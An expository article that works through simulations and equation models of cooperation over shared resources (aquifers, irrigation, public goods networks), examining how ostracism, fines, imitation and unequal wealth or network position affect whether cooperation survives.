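The farmers then sell their crops. More effort and more water both increase the crop, with diminishing returns, and each farmer's income is proportional to their effort. A cooperator earns 0.123 of the model's units of money and a defector earns 0.307.

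Cooperators recognise defectors by their larger crops and refuse to help them, for example by not lending them machinery. Tavoni and colleagues call this equity-driven ostracism. It costs each defector

ω × (defector's income − cooperator's income) / defector's income

where ω is the strength of the ostracism. It depends on how many people cooperate, and is close to zero when 30% do, 124 when half do, 297 when 70% do and 338 when everyone does. Here 70% cooperate, so each defector loses 60% of 297, or 178, and ends up with 129.

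At the end of the year, the computer picks two farmers at random. If the second is better off, the first may copy the second's strategy, and a larger gap makes this more likely. Defectors are slightly ahead, so a cooperator paired with one may switch. If nobody switches, the next year goes differently.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Water at the start | 80 | 66 |
| Cooperator's income | 123 | 113 |
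| Defector's income from pumping | 307 | 281 |
| Defector's loss from ostracism | 178 | 178 |
| What the defector keeps | 129 | 103 |

With less water, a defector earns less from pumping but ostracism hurts just as much, so the defector may now switch to cooperating. In general, cooperation spreads in this model whenever ω is larger than a defector's income from pumping, so plentiful water favours defectors.

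In some models, agents also decide on the rules. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* describes a simulated public goods game that starts with no punishment, and agents propose punishments for those who give nothing. The group adopts a proposal if cooperators gain at once and those who give nothing can expect to earn more in the long run than under the current punishment. Agents who give nothing are the majority at first, but they can still gain from a punishment because it leads others to contribute to the shared fund. Li and colleagues describe simulations in which agents can also rewrite a rule, for instance by changing "may" to "must not", and in which groups arrive at quotas or take turns without outside help.

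### How agents decide

The farmers in the aquifer model use an imitation rule, so they need to know only how one other person is doing. When a large population follows such a rule and everyone meets at random, strategies spread approximately according to the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate proportional to the difference between its payoff and the average payoff.

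An agent that uses best response expects everyone else to repeat their last move, and chooses the harvest that would then give it the highest payoff. In the eight-player game, the best response is 36 tokens minus half the total that the other seven put in. If all eight have 25 tokens each and start at the group optimum of 4.5, they all put in about 20 in the next round. The yield is then so poor that each agent's best response is to put in nothing, and after that they all alternate between 25 and nothing. If only one agent moves at a time, the same rule leads them to the equilibrium of 8 tokens each. Whether the harvest settles down can therefore depend on whether the program updates its agents all at once or one at a time.

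A satisficing agent has a target income and changes its behaviour only if it earns less. At the group optimum of the eight-player game, each player earns 40.5 cents a round above the wage. An agent with a target of 30 cents would keep its harvest the same and never find out that it could earn about 76 cents by putting in 10 tokens. If the others took so much that its income fell below 30 cents, it would start trying other harvests.

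In reinforcement learning, an agent keeps a score for each possible harvest and usually picks the one with the highest score. After each round, it moves the score of the harvest it chose towards what it earned. With a learning rate of 0.1, if the score for 8 tokens is 20 cents and the agent earns 16, the score falls to 19.6. Since the agent learns only from its own experience, it must sometimes try harvests that look worse.

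Agents can also respond to the state of the resource or to the majority. In *Impact of resource availability and conformity effect on sustainability of common-pool resources*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculate the share of cooperators a group must start with to be sure of keeping its stock. Suppose a group of only cooperators would harvest at 0.7 times the growth rate of a small stock, and a group of only defectors at 1.1 times that rate. If agents become more cooperative as the stock shrinks, a starting share of 25% is enough. If they follow the majority, the group needs at least 50%, because a cooperating minority shrinks even when it is large enough to save the stock.

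Which of these rules real people use is a question for experiments, and some researchers fit simulations to laboratory data to answer it.

### Where an endowment enters

None of these rules involves wealth. To study inequality, a modeller has to decide what an endowment does in the simulation, and this choice can determine the result.

Most directly, an endowment can set an agent's harvesting capacity, as in the game theory above. It can also set the scale of an agent's income. If farmers use shared water on private fields, someone with three times as much land may earn three times as much from the same strategy and gain three times as much by defecting. A punishment of fixed size then deters poor farmers more than rich ones.

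Wealth can also affect whom agents imitate. If some farmers in the first simulated year earned three times the amounts in the table, a rich cooperator would earn 369 and a poor defector 129. The poor defector might then switch to cooperation, even though defectors would earn slightly more than cooperators of equal wealth. A poor cooperator who met a rich defector might switch to defection. Whatever the rich do would therefore tend to spread. If agents compared income per field instead, wealth would not have this effect.

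An agent's position in a network matters when agents deal only with their neighbours. According to Li and colleagues, much of the early literature suggests that inequality destabilises cooperation, but in some simulated networks rich, well-connected agents help pay for enforcement, which makes others follow the rules.

Finally, agents may care about fairness. In the aquifer model, ostracism depends on how much more a farmer earns than a cooperator. All farmers in the model have the same access to water, so anyone who earns more must be a defector. But if some farmers had more land than others, the same formula would also lead villagers to ostracise a rich farmer who obeyed the rules, unless the modeller let them take land into account.

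### Equations and agents

Researchers studied norms of restraint with equations before they simulated them with agents. *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use* (Sethi and Somanathan, 1996) divides harvesters into three groups. Cooperators hold back, defectors take more, and enforcers hold back and also punish every defector. Each group grows or shrinks according to the replicator equation.

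In one numerical example, ten people share a resource, and each punishment lowers the defector's payoff by 0.8 and the enforcer's by 0.1. When almost everyone holds back, a defector earns about 1.56 more than a cooperator before any punishment. It therefore takes two enforcers to make defecting unprofitable, since together they lower the defector's payoff by 1.6. If there are comfortably more than two, the few defectors disappear before the number of enforcers has fallen much. Enforcers then have nobody to punish and earn as much as cooperators. But if nearly everyone defects, a lone enforcer loses 0.9 by punishing nine people, while each of them loses only 0.8 and also earns more from the resource. The enforcer earns less than the defectors, so enforcers disappear.

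The group therefore ends up with either no defectors or only defectors, depending on its initial makeup. A mixture can't last because cooperators who don't punish earn more than enforcers while there are defectors to punish.

A temporary shock can therefore end cooperation permanently. Suppose the price of fish rises until a defector earns 2.5 more than a cooperator. The group then needs four enforcers, and if it has only three, defection spreads. When the price falls again, people go on defecting, because a group of defectors is stable at any price.

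In the model of Tavoni and colleagues, all cooperators ostracise defectors, and having more defectors to ostracise doesn't reduce their earnings. No one gains by leaving enforcement to others, so cooperators and defectors can coexist. With the parameters of the simulated year and the water at its resting level, defectors take over if fewer than about 62% of farmers cooperate at the start. Otherwise the village settles at about 82% cooperators. At that point, a defector earns 326 from pumping and loses 196 through ostracism, which leaves 130, the same as a cooperator earns. If everyone cooperated, each farmer would earn 169.

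Some defectors survive because ostracism hardly gets stronger once most of the village cooperates, while the water that cooperators save keeps making defection more profitable. Ostracism eliminates defectors if they pump less than about twice as much as cooperators.

Both models treat the share of cooperators as changing smoothly, although in a village of 50 it can only change in steps of 2 percentage points. Sethi and Somanathan acknowledge this simplification but argue that random shocks would very rarely move a group from one stable outcome to the other.

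Schlüter and colleagues tested this kind of approximation by simulating the farmers one by one. The agents mostly behaved as the equations predicted, but chance meetings sometimes ended cooperation where the equations predicted coexistence. For example, when defectors are the greediest in the model and pump 3.78 times as much as cooperators, the equations predict that a village of 50 settles at about 35 cooperators but collapses if it has fewer than about 30. Defectors do better than cooperators while water is plentiful, so a few unlucky meetings can take the village below 30 cooperators before the water level falls.

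Random variation in rainfall also affects cooperation. Tavoni and colleagues argue from their equations that it helps, because it lowers the average amount of water and so makes defecting less profitable. In the simulations, large variation did help, but small variation made overuse more likely. Defectors profited from the occasional wet years, and cooperators slowly lost their ability to punish them until cooperation collapsed.

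*Commitment & cooperation in social dilemmas with diverse individual preferences* simulates agents who can make commitments but pay a penalty for breaking them. Commitments increased cooperation less when agents differed in their willingness to cooperate, but they still kept well-meaning agents from becoming uncooperative.

Equations can also explain what a simulation has found. When Schlüter and colleagues connected the resources of two simulated communities, cooperation in one could make cooperation in the other collapse, because the resource that the first community saved flowed to the second and made defecting there more profitable. Ringsmuth, Lade and Schlüter (2019), in *Cross-scale cooperation enables sustainable use of a common-pool resource*, derived the same effect from equations and showed that even weak ostracism between the communities can prevent it.

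### Twenty rules or three equations

Simulating individuals is sometimes unnecessary. In *Cooperation, Defection, and the Commons*, Vasellini, Cecconi and Vilone (2026) used three equations to try to reproduce an agent-based model of Aksum, an ancient civilisation in what is now northern Ethiopia. Vasellini had led the study that built the agent-based model.

The simulation has about twenty rules. Agents start at 698 archaeological sites, move towards fertile land, use up food, store what is left and have children. Cooperators give 10% of their stores to a local project, while defectors give nothing. If the contributions reach a threshold, the surrounding land becomes more fertile, but the improvement fades unless agents keep contributing. In 100 runs with these projects, the population peaked at around 3,200 on average, compared with 2,400 in 100 runs without them. In both cases it then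 settled at roughly 2,100.

The equations track the number of cooperators, the number of defectors and the capacity of the land. In each generation, cooperators multiply by 2.860 and defectors by 2.995, and then overcrowding reduces both groups by the same proportion. The capacity of the land starts at 1 and rises by 0.0033 per generation as long as at least half the population cooperates. Once fewer than half cooperate, it falls by 0.0015 per generation until it is back at 1.

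Because overcrowding affects both groups equally, the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls by 4.5% per generation, whatever the state of the land. Better land therefore makes the population boom bigger but doesn't prolong it. The ratio starts at 63 to 1, so defectors become the majority after about 90 generations. By then, the capacity of the land has grown by 30%. It then returns to its original level, and so does the population.

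Vasellini and colleagues list nine features of the simulation and find that the equations reproduce seven, including the higher peak and the identical final population. The equations do not reproduce the later peak when cooperators give more, or the share of cooperators, which stays at about 40% in the simulation but falls to zero in the equations. In the simulation, but not in the equations, children sometimes adopt a different strategy from their parents, and cooperators contribute only at the project sites.

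So the detail about individuals adds little to an account of the population, but it matters a lot for how many people cooperate. The comparison is also a fairly lenient test, because it concerns the shape of the curves rather than their exact values, and the researchers chose the nine features themselves. The equations can't show the effects of inequality because they don't represent how much food each person has.

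The equations work as well as they do partly because the land affects cooperators and defectors in the same way. In the aquifer model, by contrast, plentiful water raises a defector's income but not the loss from ostracism, so the state of the resource helps determine which strategy spreads.

### Checking a simulation

A model with random meetings can give a different result each time, so researchers run it many times. Averaging all the runs can mislead. If half end with 80% cooperators and half with none, the average is 40%, which no run produced. Schlüter and colleagues ran each setting 50 times, and where some runs ended in coexistence and others in collapse, they averaged only the runs with the more common outcome. This avoids the problem, but it makes a village that collapses in 20 of 50 runs look as secure as one that never collapses.

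Statistical tests are less useful for agent-based models than for experiments with people. Additional runs take very little effort, so a researcher can make even a tiny difference statistically significant by running the model more often. The size of the difference is therefore more informative than its statistical significance.

Sensitivity analysis checks whether a result holds when the parameters change. In the Aksum simulation, raising the cooperators' gifts from 10% to 50% of their stores made the peak much higher but changed the final population by only a few per cent. The aquifer equations are more sensitive. Tavoni and colleagues varied the maximum strength of ostracism, which is 340 in the units used above. When they raised it to 2,000, coexistence disappeared, and the village ended up with only cooperators or only defectors, as in Sethi and Somanathan's model. When the maximum was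 below about 200, full cooperation was no longer possible.

Researchers also switch off one mechanism at a time, as Vasellini and colleagues did when they compared Aksum with and without the local projects. *A norm knockout method on indirect reciprocity to reveal indispensable norms* similarly removes norms from a simulated population with 16 norms for judging others' behaviour, to find out which ones cooperation depends on.

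To test the effect of inequality, a modeller can compare a model with unequal endowments to the same model with the same total divided equally. If cooperation differs, the modeller can switch off the ways inequality might affect it one by one, for example by letting agents compare income per field so that wealth no longer affects whom they imitate. This method can miss a mechanism when another is enough to produce the same result. If imitation and unequal harvesting capacity can each destroy cooperation alone, the modeller has to switch off both to see their effect.

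Other researchers need the program to repeat such checks. The Computational Model Library, a public archive, holds a version of the aquifer model in which users can change how many agents compare incomes at each step.

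## Simulations in which unequal wealth weakens cooperation

*The resilience of social norms of cooperation under resource scarcity and inequality* (Nhim, Richter and Zhu, 2019) simulates 100 farmers who irrigate from one river and whose wealth is the size of their fields. In the simulations, cooperation often collapses when some farms are much larger than others. Readers can work out why from the published parameters.

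### Two harvests from one river

Rain brings the river about 700,000 cubic metres of water a year, with a standard deviation of 200,000. Farmers can use the water in the rainy season or leave it for the dry season, when crops respond better to water and sell for more. In the rainy season, a hectare that gets w cubic metres yields 2w − w²/1500 kilograms. The yield is highest, at 1,500 kilograms, when w is 1,500. At 25 cents a kilogram and a cost of $200 per hectare, the profit is $175. In the dry season, the yield is 2.5w − w²/1500 and the price is 30 cents, so a hectare with the highest yield makes $503.

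Suppose every farmer has 3 hectares. In an average year there are 7,000 cubic metres of water per farmer, too little to water the fields fully in both seasons. Defectors ignore the dry season and use 4,500 cubic metres in the rainy season. If all farmers defect, each has 2,500 left for the dry season and earns $1,383 a year. Cooperators divide their share so that the last cubic metre earns as much in one season as in the other. They use about 2,800 in the rainy season and leave 4,200 for the dry season. If all farmers cooperate, each earns $1,739 a year.

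In the dry season the farmers divide the remaining water equally, even with those who saved none. A single defector among cooperators therefore gains about $161 in the rainy season and costs the village about $320 in the dry season, but bears only about $3 of that loss.

Peer punishment can offset the gain. Each farmer meets one other farmer a year on average. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator spends $400 to punish the defector, who loses $600. This loss could represent damaged property or social disapproval. Farmers then pair up at random, as in the aquifer model, and the one who did worse that year copies the other with a probability equal to the difference between their results divided by the sum. For example, a farmer who ends the year with $900 has a 25% chance of copying one who ends it with $1,500.

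### Why every run ends at an extreme

Nhim and colleagues ran each setting 100 times, and every run ended with either all the farmers cooperating or none of them. Without punishment, defectors earn $161 a year more than cooperators. If half the village cooperates, a defector loses an average of $300 a year to punishment and a cooperator spends $200 on punishing. This narrows the gap by only $100, so defectors still earn more. If 60% cooperate, defectors lose $360 and cooperators spend $160, and the $200 difference is enough to put cooperators ahead. Cooperators start to earn more than defectors when about 56% of the village cooperates.

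Each switch also makes the next one more likely. When a farmer starts cooperating, the remaining defectors face a greater risk of punishment, and the other cooperators have one fewer person to punish. Since farmers only copy strategies that someone else is using, a strategy that has died out can't return. Sethi and Somanathan's equations also lead to either no defectors or only defectors, for much the same reason.

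The simulations fit this arithmetic fairly well. Villages that started with between 40% and 60% cooperators could end up cooperating or not. For a village that starts with half its members cooperating, the arithmetic gives a smallest effective fine of about $720, or 1.8 times what the punisher pays, and in the simulations every run reached full cooperation when the fine was more than twice what the punisher paid.

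Drought raises the tipping point for cooperation. With 600,000 cubic metres in the river, cooperators save more of their share for the dry season and fall $281 behind defectors, so the tipping point is 68% of the village. With slightly more than a million cubic metres, there is enough water for both seasons without anyone holding back, and the tipping point drops to 40%. Scarcity therefore undermines cooperation here, whereas in the aquifer model it could help by making defection less profitable. A higher dry-season price also undermines cooperation. It makes saving water more valuable to the village, but cooperators then save more and fall further behind.

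### Large farms and flat fines

Nhim and colleagues then gave farmers different amounts of land. In one version, half the farms were small, averaging 2 hectares, and half were large, averaging 4. Cooperation emerged only if farm sizes differed little and the river was either very full or very steady. A larger share of large farms made drought more damaging, but scarcity may partly explain this, since replacing small farms with large ones increases the land irrigated from the same river.

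The fine is the same for everyone, but income grows with land. In a year with plenty of water, each hectare earns $678, so 4 hectares bring in $2,712 and 2 hectares $1,356. The gap is more than twice the $600 fine. Suppose a cooperator with 2 hectares pays $400 to punish a defector with 4. The defector still has $2,112, while the cooperator has $956. If the computer then pairs them, the cooperator has a 38% chance of copying the defector, up from 33% before the punishment, because $400 is a larger part of the small farmer's income than $600 is of the large farmer's.

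In an average year the gap is smaller, because the model divides the dry-season water equally among farmers, regardless of how much land they have. The table shows incomes in dollars when exactly half the farmers in each farm-size group cooperate and everyone plants all their land in both seasons.

| | 2 hectares, cooperator | 2 hectares, defector | 4 hectares, cooperator | 4 hectares, defector |
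|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy season | 350 | 350 | 176 | 700 |
| Dry season | 993 | 993 | 1,166 | 1,166 |
| Average cost of punishment | −200 | −300 | −200 | −300 |
| Total | 1,143 | 1,043 | 1,143 | 1,566 |

Farmers with 2 hectares give up nothing by cooperating, because 7,000 cubic metres of water is enough to irrigate their land fully in both seasons. A cooperator with 4 hectares gets the same amount of water and gives up $524 in the rainy season. The fine is therefore more than enough to deter small farmers, but it is far too small to deter large ones. Cooperating is the better choice for large farmers only if more than 92% of the village cooperates.

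Poor farmers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a rich neighbour's success. A small farmer who cooperates may see a large defector end the year with $1,566 and start defecting too. But the small farmer still has less land, and ends up with $1,043 instead of $1,143. Nhim and colleagues suggest that this kind of imitation is one reason land inequality hurts cooperation.

Such mistakes can also help cooperation, since a poor defector may copy a rich cooperator. They harm cooperation overall when rich defectors earn much more than rich cooperators, as in the table. In a very wet year, the two earn the same before punishment, so copying the rich favours neither strategy much. Averaged over both farm sizes, defecting is worth $262 in an average year, compared with $161 when all farms have 3 hectares. The tipping point rises from 56% cooperators to about 66%.

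Differences in skill, meaning how much a farmer harvests from the same land and water, had only a weak effect on cooperation. An unskilled defector may do badly even if punished only mildly, while a very skilled one may prosper despite heavy punishment, so it becomes harder to tell from people's incomes which strategy works. Skill differences made full cooperation less likely when the river varied a lot from year to year. When water was scarce, cooperation collapsed whatever the farmers' skills.

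The equations suggest why skill matters less than land. Suppose everyone has 3 hectares, but half the farmers are a third more skilled than average and the other half a third less. All cooperators still hold back the same amount of water. Defecting is worth $215 to a more skilled farmer and $108 to a less skilled one, so the average is still $161.

### Fines by the hectare

A village could set the fine at $200 per hectare, so that a defector with 4 hectares loses $800 and one with 2 hectares loses $400. Large farmers would then do better by cooperating once 77% of the village cooperated, instead of 92%. But the threshold for small farmers would rise from 40% to 50%, because their fine would be lower while punishing others would still cost them $400. If only half the village cooperated, the fine for a farmer with 4 hectares would have to be about $1,450 to make cooperating worthwhile.

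Scaled fines would not stop the poor from copying the rich either. In a wet year, a large defector would still have $1,912 after paying an $800 fine, more than the $1,356 a small cooperator earns.

Farmers could instead compare their incomes per hectare. In this model that would overcorrect, because an equal share of the dry-season water amounts to more per hectare on a small farm. In the table, a small cooperator ends up with $571 per hectare and a large defector with $392, so large farmers would tend to copy small ones. If farmers compared themselves only with others who had the same amount of land, small farmers would start cooperating and large ones would keep defecting. Imitation would no longer mislead the poor, but almost no extra water would stay in the river in an average year, since small farmers use the same amount whether they cooperate or defect. Saving water depends on the large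 farmers, so the village would still need to set a much higher fine for them or require them to give up less.

Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, study imitation among unequal people more generally. They distinguish between copying people who earn more and considering one's own situation, for instance by comparing one's earnings with what one would earn by acting differently. They prove that, in games where defectors earn more than cooperators, copying puts an upper limit on how often people cooperate. In a public goods game with unequal contributions, people who considered their own alternatives could exceed this limit. The proof doesn't apply directly to the irrigation model, where punishment can make cooperators earn more than defectors. Large farmers in that model who considered their own alternatives would also see, correctly, that defecting usually earns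 them more.

Nhim and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. Punishing a defector costs the same however common defection is, although people probably find it harder to punish something that most of their neighbours do. Rich farmers may also get more than an equal share of the dry-season water, which would widen the income gap. They describe the model as entirely theoretical and say that it can't predict what will happen in real villages.

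### Voting in an unequal group

*The Role of Wealth Inequality on Collective Action* (Ale Ebrahim Dehkordi, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2021) models agents who make their own rules for harvesting a shared resource that grows logistically. Each agent starts with between 1,000 and 2,000 units of energy, which stands for wealth, and chooses its first strategy at random. An agent whose energy falls below a threshold copies a neighbour, tries something new, or goes back to the strategy that has worked best for it. Later the agents vote, and the most popular strategy becomes a rule for everyone. If too many agents are dissatisfied with the rule, they choose another. Cooperation is the share of agents who both voted and obeyed the rule.

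A rule emerged in 151 of 200 runs. Across these runs, the correlation between the Gini coefficient and cooperation was about −0.03, which is practically none. In the 143 runs with a Gini of at least 0.2, it was −0.555, so inequality statistically accounts for about 31% of the variation in cooperation. The clear relationship therefore seems to appear only when the other eight runs are left out. Ale Ebrahim Dehkordi and colleagues treat those eight separately because they are few and show no stable pattern.

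The negative correlation also results largely from how the modellers programmed the agents. An agent becomes less likely to vote and more likely to cheat when its energy differs greatly from its neighbours' average. This assumption is reasonable because it comes from an experiment in which people could see one another's wealth. But a simulation that contains it can't test whether wealth gaps reduce cooperation, only whether reactions to nearby gaps add up to a pattern in the whole group. They may not, since a group can be very unequal while most agents are about as rich as their neighbours.

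Ale Ebrahim Dehkordi and colleagues measured the Gini at the end of each run, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Starting energies between 1,000 and 2,000 can't produce a Gini above about 0.17. Inequality therefore grew in all 143 runs. Cheating may have contributed, because an agent who ignores the rule can harvest more than its neighbours.

Scaling the fines would probably have little direct effect on cheating in this model, because agents cheat in response to wealth gaps and don't weigh the gain against the penalty. But larger fines for rich cheaters would shrink the gaps between neighbours and so raise cooperation indirectly. Better imitation would also change little, since agents copy one another only when they are short of energy. Changing how agents judge the gaps would matter more, for example if they excused a neighbour who had simply started out richer. The most informative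 check would be to switch off the reaction to wealth gaps and see whether any correlation remained.

### Conflict in Uganda

*Modeling resource conflict and inequality in fragile systems* (Katende, 2026) simulates a setting in which inequality and cooperation affect each other at every step. The model places 250 agents on an 80 by 80 grid that represents Uganda, with more agents where more people live, and uses rainfall to set the quality of the land. Each agent has resources, a level of power, a set of values expressed as a single number, and a propensity to cooperate between 0 and 1.

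When two agents interact, each gains 0.75 times the product of their propensities to cooperate. Each also loses an amount that Katende calls conflict pressure:

S = 0.30 × (power gap) + 0.20 × (values gap) + 0.35 × (resource gap) + 0.15 × (environmental stress)

Land quality and environmental stress have smaller effects on an agent's wealth, which can't fall below zero. The agents become more cooperative if the gain from cooperation is larger than S and less cooperative if it is smaller.

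At the start, the average propensity to cooperate is 0.547, so two average agents gain 0.224 from each other. The power, values and environment terms add up to about 0.186, judging by their averages at the end of the simulation. A resource gap of 0.11, about a fifth of what an average agent owns at first, is then enough to make cooperation fall. Lower cooperation reduces the gain from the next meeting, which pushes cooperation down further.

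Averaged over 20 runs, cooperation fell from 0.547 to 0.118 in 120 steps, while the Gini coefficient rose from 0.192 to 0.868. The final Gini is the same as if 13% of the agents shared everything equally and the rest had nothing.

As in the voting model, wealth gaps reduce cooperation because the modeller wrote this effect into the equations. But low cooperation also increases inequality. Although the model has no fines, conflict acts much like a flat fine, because both agents lose the same amount however much they own. Suppose two agents with resources of 1.0 and 0.2 meet, and both have a propensity to cooperate of 0.5. Each gains 0.19 from cooperation and loses 0.47 through conflict. Leaving out the small effects of land and stress, the richer agent ends up with 0.72 and the poorer one with nothing. If conflict took the same percentage of each agent's resources, the ratio between their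 holdings would not change. Agents in this model never copy one another, so imitation plays no part in the decline in cooperation.

Katende also varied eleven parameters together in 640 runs. Stronger institutional support (the 0.75 in the gain from cooperation) went with a lower final Gini, with a partial rank correlation of −0.36. Since this parameter acts only through cooperation, the result is evidence that cooperation reduces inequality in the model. A larger weight on resource gaps went with a higher Gini (0.37), but it was not among the three strongest influences on cooperation, which were institutional support (0.87), the speed at which agents change their behaviour (−0.67) and the weight on environmental stress (−0.65). Environmental stress also increased inequality, so the fall in cooperation and the rise in inequality partly have a common cause.

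These results reflect the model's equations more than conditions in Uganda. Katende did not fit the parameters to field data, and warns that the simulated levels of inequality and cooperation change with the number of agents and the size of the grid.

### Which comes first

In both the voting model and the Uganda model, inequality changes during the run, so a high Gini at the end could be a cause of low cooperation or a result of it. Inequality can also accompany overuse when no one cooperated in the first place, so seeing both at the end of a simulation doesn't show that inequality destroyed cooperation. *Technology driven inequality leads to poverty and resource depletion* (Mirza, Richter and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 people who each harvest whatever brings the largest immediate profit. Richer people can buy better equipment, such as an electric pump in place of a hand pump, which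 makes them richer still. This can leave a few rich people, many poor ones and a depleted resource.

Inequality and cooperation can also increase together. In *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation* (2026), everyone starts with the same wealth. Those who keep cooperating grow exponentially richer, those who keep defecting stay at their starting wealth, and cooperation nearly always takes over for a broad range of costs. Cooperation produces the inequality, which grows as cooperation spreads.

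Cause and effect are easier to separate in the irrigation model, because Nhim and colleagues fix each farm's size for the whole run. If villages with the same total land and the same river collapse more often when their farms are less equal, land inequality must be the cause within the model. A modeller could run a similar test on the other two models by starting groups with different Gini coefficients and restoring the original distribution of wealth after every step, so that a loss of cooperation could not make the group more unequal.

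## Simulations in which unequal wealth or position helps cooperation

In the irrigation model, small farmers copy large farmers who defect and do well. If the rich cooperated, copying could spread restraint instead, as it does in several simulations. Most of these simulations use a public goods game or a two-person dilemma, so the agents don't deplete a stock by harvesting.

### Rich benefactors

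Ádám Kun and Ulf Dieckmann, of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, simulated people who have unequal access to resources and interact only with those near them. They compared equal and unequal divisions of the same total wealth. According to the institute's press release, *Wealth inequality can promote cooperation* (2013), a somewhat unequal division led more people to cooperate than an equal one when defectors earned far more than cooperators, as when train tickets are expensive and inspectors are rare. When defectors earned only slightly more, inequality reduced cooperation.

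Kun and Dieckmann suggest that cooperation can spread because rich people who cooperate encourage cooperation around them and benefit from it themselves. Stilwell, O'Brien and colleagues (2020), in *Resource heterogeneity and the evolution of public goods cooperation*, consider the mechanism unclear. A simplified example, which is not Kun and Dieckmann's model, shows how it could work.

Suppose each person on a grid plays with four neighbours. A cooperator earns 1 from each neighbour who cooperates, a defector earns 1.8, and nobody earns anything from a neighbour who defects. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 3, while a defector with two earns 3.6. Someone who lives next to both will probably copy the defector. But if the cooperator is rich and earns twice as much from the same interactions, they earn 6 to the defector's 3.6, and cooperation spreads.

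If a defector earns only 1.2 from each cooperating neighbour, their total is 2.4, and the cooperator is ahead without being rich. But a rich defector earns 4.8, and people copy them. Unequal wealth can therefore help cooperation where it would otherwise lose and harm it where it would otherwise win. Rich cooperators have one lasting advantage over rich defectors. A rich cooperator's income rises when neighbours copy them, while a rich defector whose neighbours copy them has fewer people left to exploit.

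Dieckmann and Kun infer that a society may do best with moderate inequality at first, then with equality once it can detect and punish cheating effectively. Kun adds that in modern societies unequal wealth only hinders cooperation. By the same reasoning, equality would suit a fishery with good monitoring.

The simulations in *Social diversity and promotion of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2007) are closer to the example. Each player has a permanent social status that raises or lowers their earnings, and the differences cancel out over the whole population. Larger differences led to more cooperation, especially when a few players had very high status. The benefit shrank when players of similar status lived close together, perhaps because a high-status cooperator then had fewer ordinary neighbours to influence. In public goods games, however, Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and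 colleagues report in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013) that an even spread of advantages works better than giving very large ones to a few players.

### A hub with nine neighbours

People can also be unequal in how many connections they have. In 2008 Santos, Santos and Pacheco simulated a public goods game on networks in which most people have a few neighbours and a handful, called hubs, have very many. Everyone hosts one game with all their neighbours and joins the games their neighbours host, so someone with k neighbours plays k + 1 games. After each round, everyone follows an imitation rule like the one in the aquifer model, but compares earnings only with one randomly chosen neighbour.

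The smallest network of this kind is a star, with one hub and, say, nine other people connected only to the hub. The hub plays ten games and each of the others plays two. If each cooperator divides one coin per round equally among their games, a cooperating hub puts 0.1 coins into each game and any other cooperator puts in 0.5. Each game multiplies the coins by 1.5 and divides them equally among its players.

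If the hub and three others cooperate, the hub's own game receives 1.6 coins and pays each of the ten players 0.24. The hub also gets 0.45 from each of its three games with cooperating neighbours and 0.075 from each of its six games with defecting ones. After subtracting the coin it contributed, the hub earns 0.24 + 1.35 + 0.45 − 1 = 1.04 coins.

| | Hub earns | Each cooperating neighbour earns | Each defecting neighbour earns |
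|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and three neighbours cooperate | 1.04 | −0.31 | 0.32 |
| Hub and all nine neighbours cooperate | 3.74 | 0.14 | – |
| Hub defects, three neighbours cooperate | 1.35 | −0.40 | 0.23 |
| Everyone defects | 0 | – | 0 |

Defecting neighbours earn more than cooperating ones, as in any public goods game. But each neighbour can see only the hub, and a cooperating hub earns more than the defecting neighbours do. They copy the hub one by one, and the hub's earnings rise from 1.04 coins to 3.74.

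A defecting hub earns even more at first, so its cooperating neighbours copy it too. As they switch to defection, the hub's income falls, eventually to zero. In an isolated star the hub would keep defecting, because none of its neighbours earns more.

In larger networks, hubs may be linked to one another, and *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of such models, uses two linked hubs to explain why cooperation spreads. Suppose a cooperating hub with nine cooperating neighbours is linked to a defecting hub with nine defecting neighbours. Under the same rules, the cooperating hub earns about 3.6 coins and the defecting hub 0.6, so the defecting hub may start to cooperate. It then earns only 0.28 coins, but its other neighbours earn 0.09, so they begin to cooperate as well.

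This advantage depends on what cooperation costs the hub. If cooperators instead pay one coin for every game, the hub pays ten coins and each cooperating neighbour pays two. With three cooperating neighbours, the hub loses 0.4 coins while its defecting neighbours earn 1.35, so the hub may copy them. A cooperating hub needs six cooperating neighbours to earn more than the defecting ones, compared with two when each cooperator pays one coin in total. A fixed total contribution is realistic for someone who divides a limited number of working hours among several groups, and a contribution per game is realistic for someone who pays a fee to each group.

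Perc and colleagues report that, with a fixed cost per person, cooperation survives at a multiplier of about 1.5 on networks with hubs and four neighbours per person on average, but needs a multiplier above 3 on a regular grid. Hubs help less when the cost is per game, as a later review, *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020), also notes.

### Connected or born rich

Each of the ten players in the star network has one coin to give, but when they all cooperate, their earnings have a Gini coefficient of 0.65. This inequality comes entirely from their positions, and it disappears if everyone defects.

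A hub that defects becomes poor because its neighbours copy it, which limits the damage it can do in a network where other hubs cooperate. A farmer born rich doesn't depend on the neighbours in this way. The farmer still has a large field after they stop cooperating, and may go on looking like someone worth copying.

The hub also succeeds partly because the work is divided unfairly. When everyone in the star cooperates, a neighbour puts 0.5 coins into the game they host and the hub puts in only 0.1, but the neighbour gets 0.45 coins from that game, compared with 0.75 if they played it alone. Meloni, Xia and Moreno (2018), in *Heterogeneous resource allocation can change social hierarchy in public goods games*, point out that a cooperating hub can therefore lower the earnings of everyone around it. Making hubs contribute more doesn't solve the problem, because Perc and colleagues report that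 this sharply reduces cooperation in simulations. Cooperation increases when poorly connected people contribute more or when the best-connected receive the largest share of what each group produces.

Meloni and colleagues also let cooperators move their money towards the games that had paid them best. This increased cooperation, but now through small, productive clusters that formed around poorly connected players rather than through hubs. Games hosted by about a quarter of the population produced 80% of the earnings, compared with almost 70% of the population when cooperators divided their money equally.

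### Hubs that follow the majority

Hubs can lead other agents only if they don't copy them. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues, 2026) repeated the network simulations with 1,000 agents who had four neighbours on average and paid a cost per game. When copying depended only on earnings, networks with hubs reached full cooperation at multipliers of 4 and 5. At 3, some runs ended in complete defection and others in high cooperation. Cooperation also took hold at a multiplier of 3 on a ring where every agent had four neighbours. Santos and colleagues had found that networks with hubs did clearly better than such a ring, but this advantage tended to disappear when Manfredi and colleagues ran the simulations for longer.

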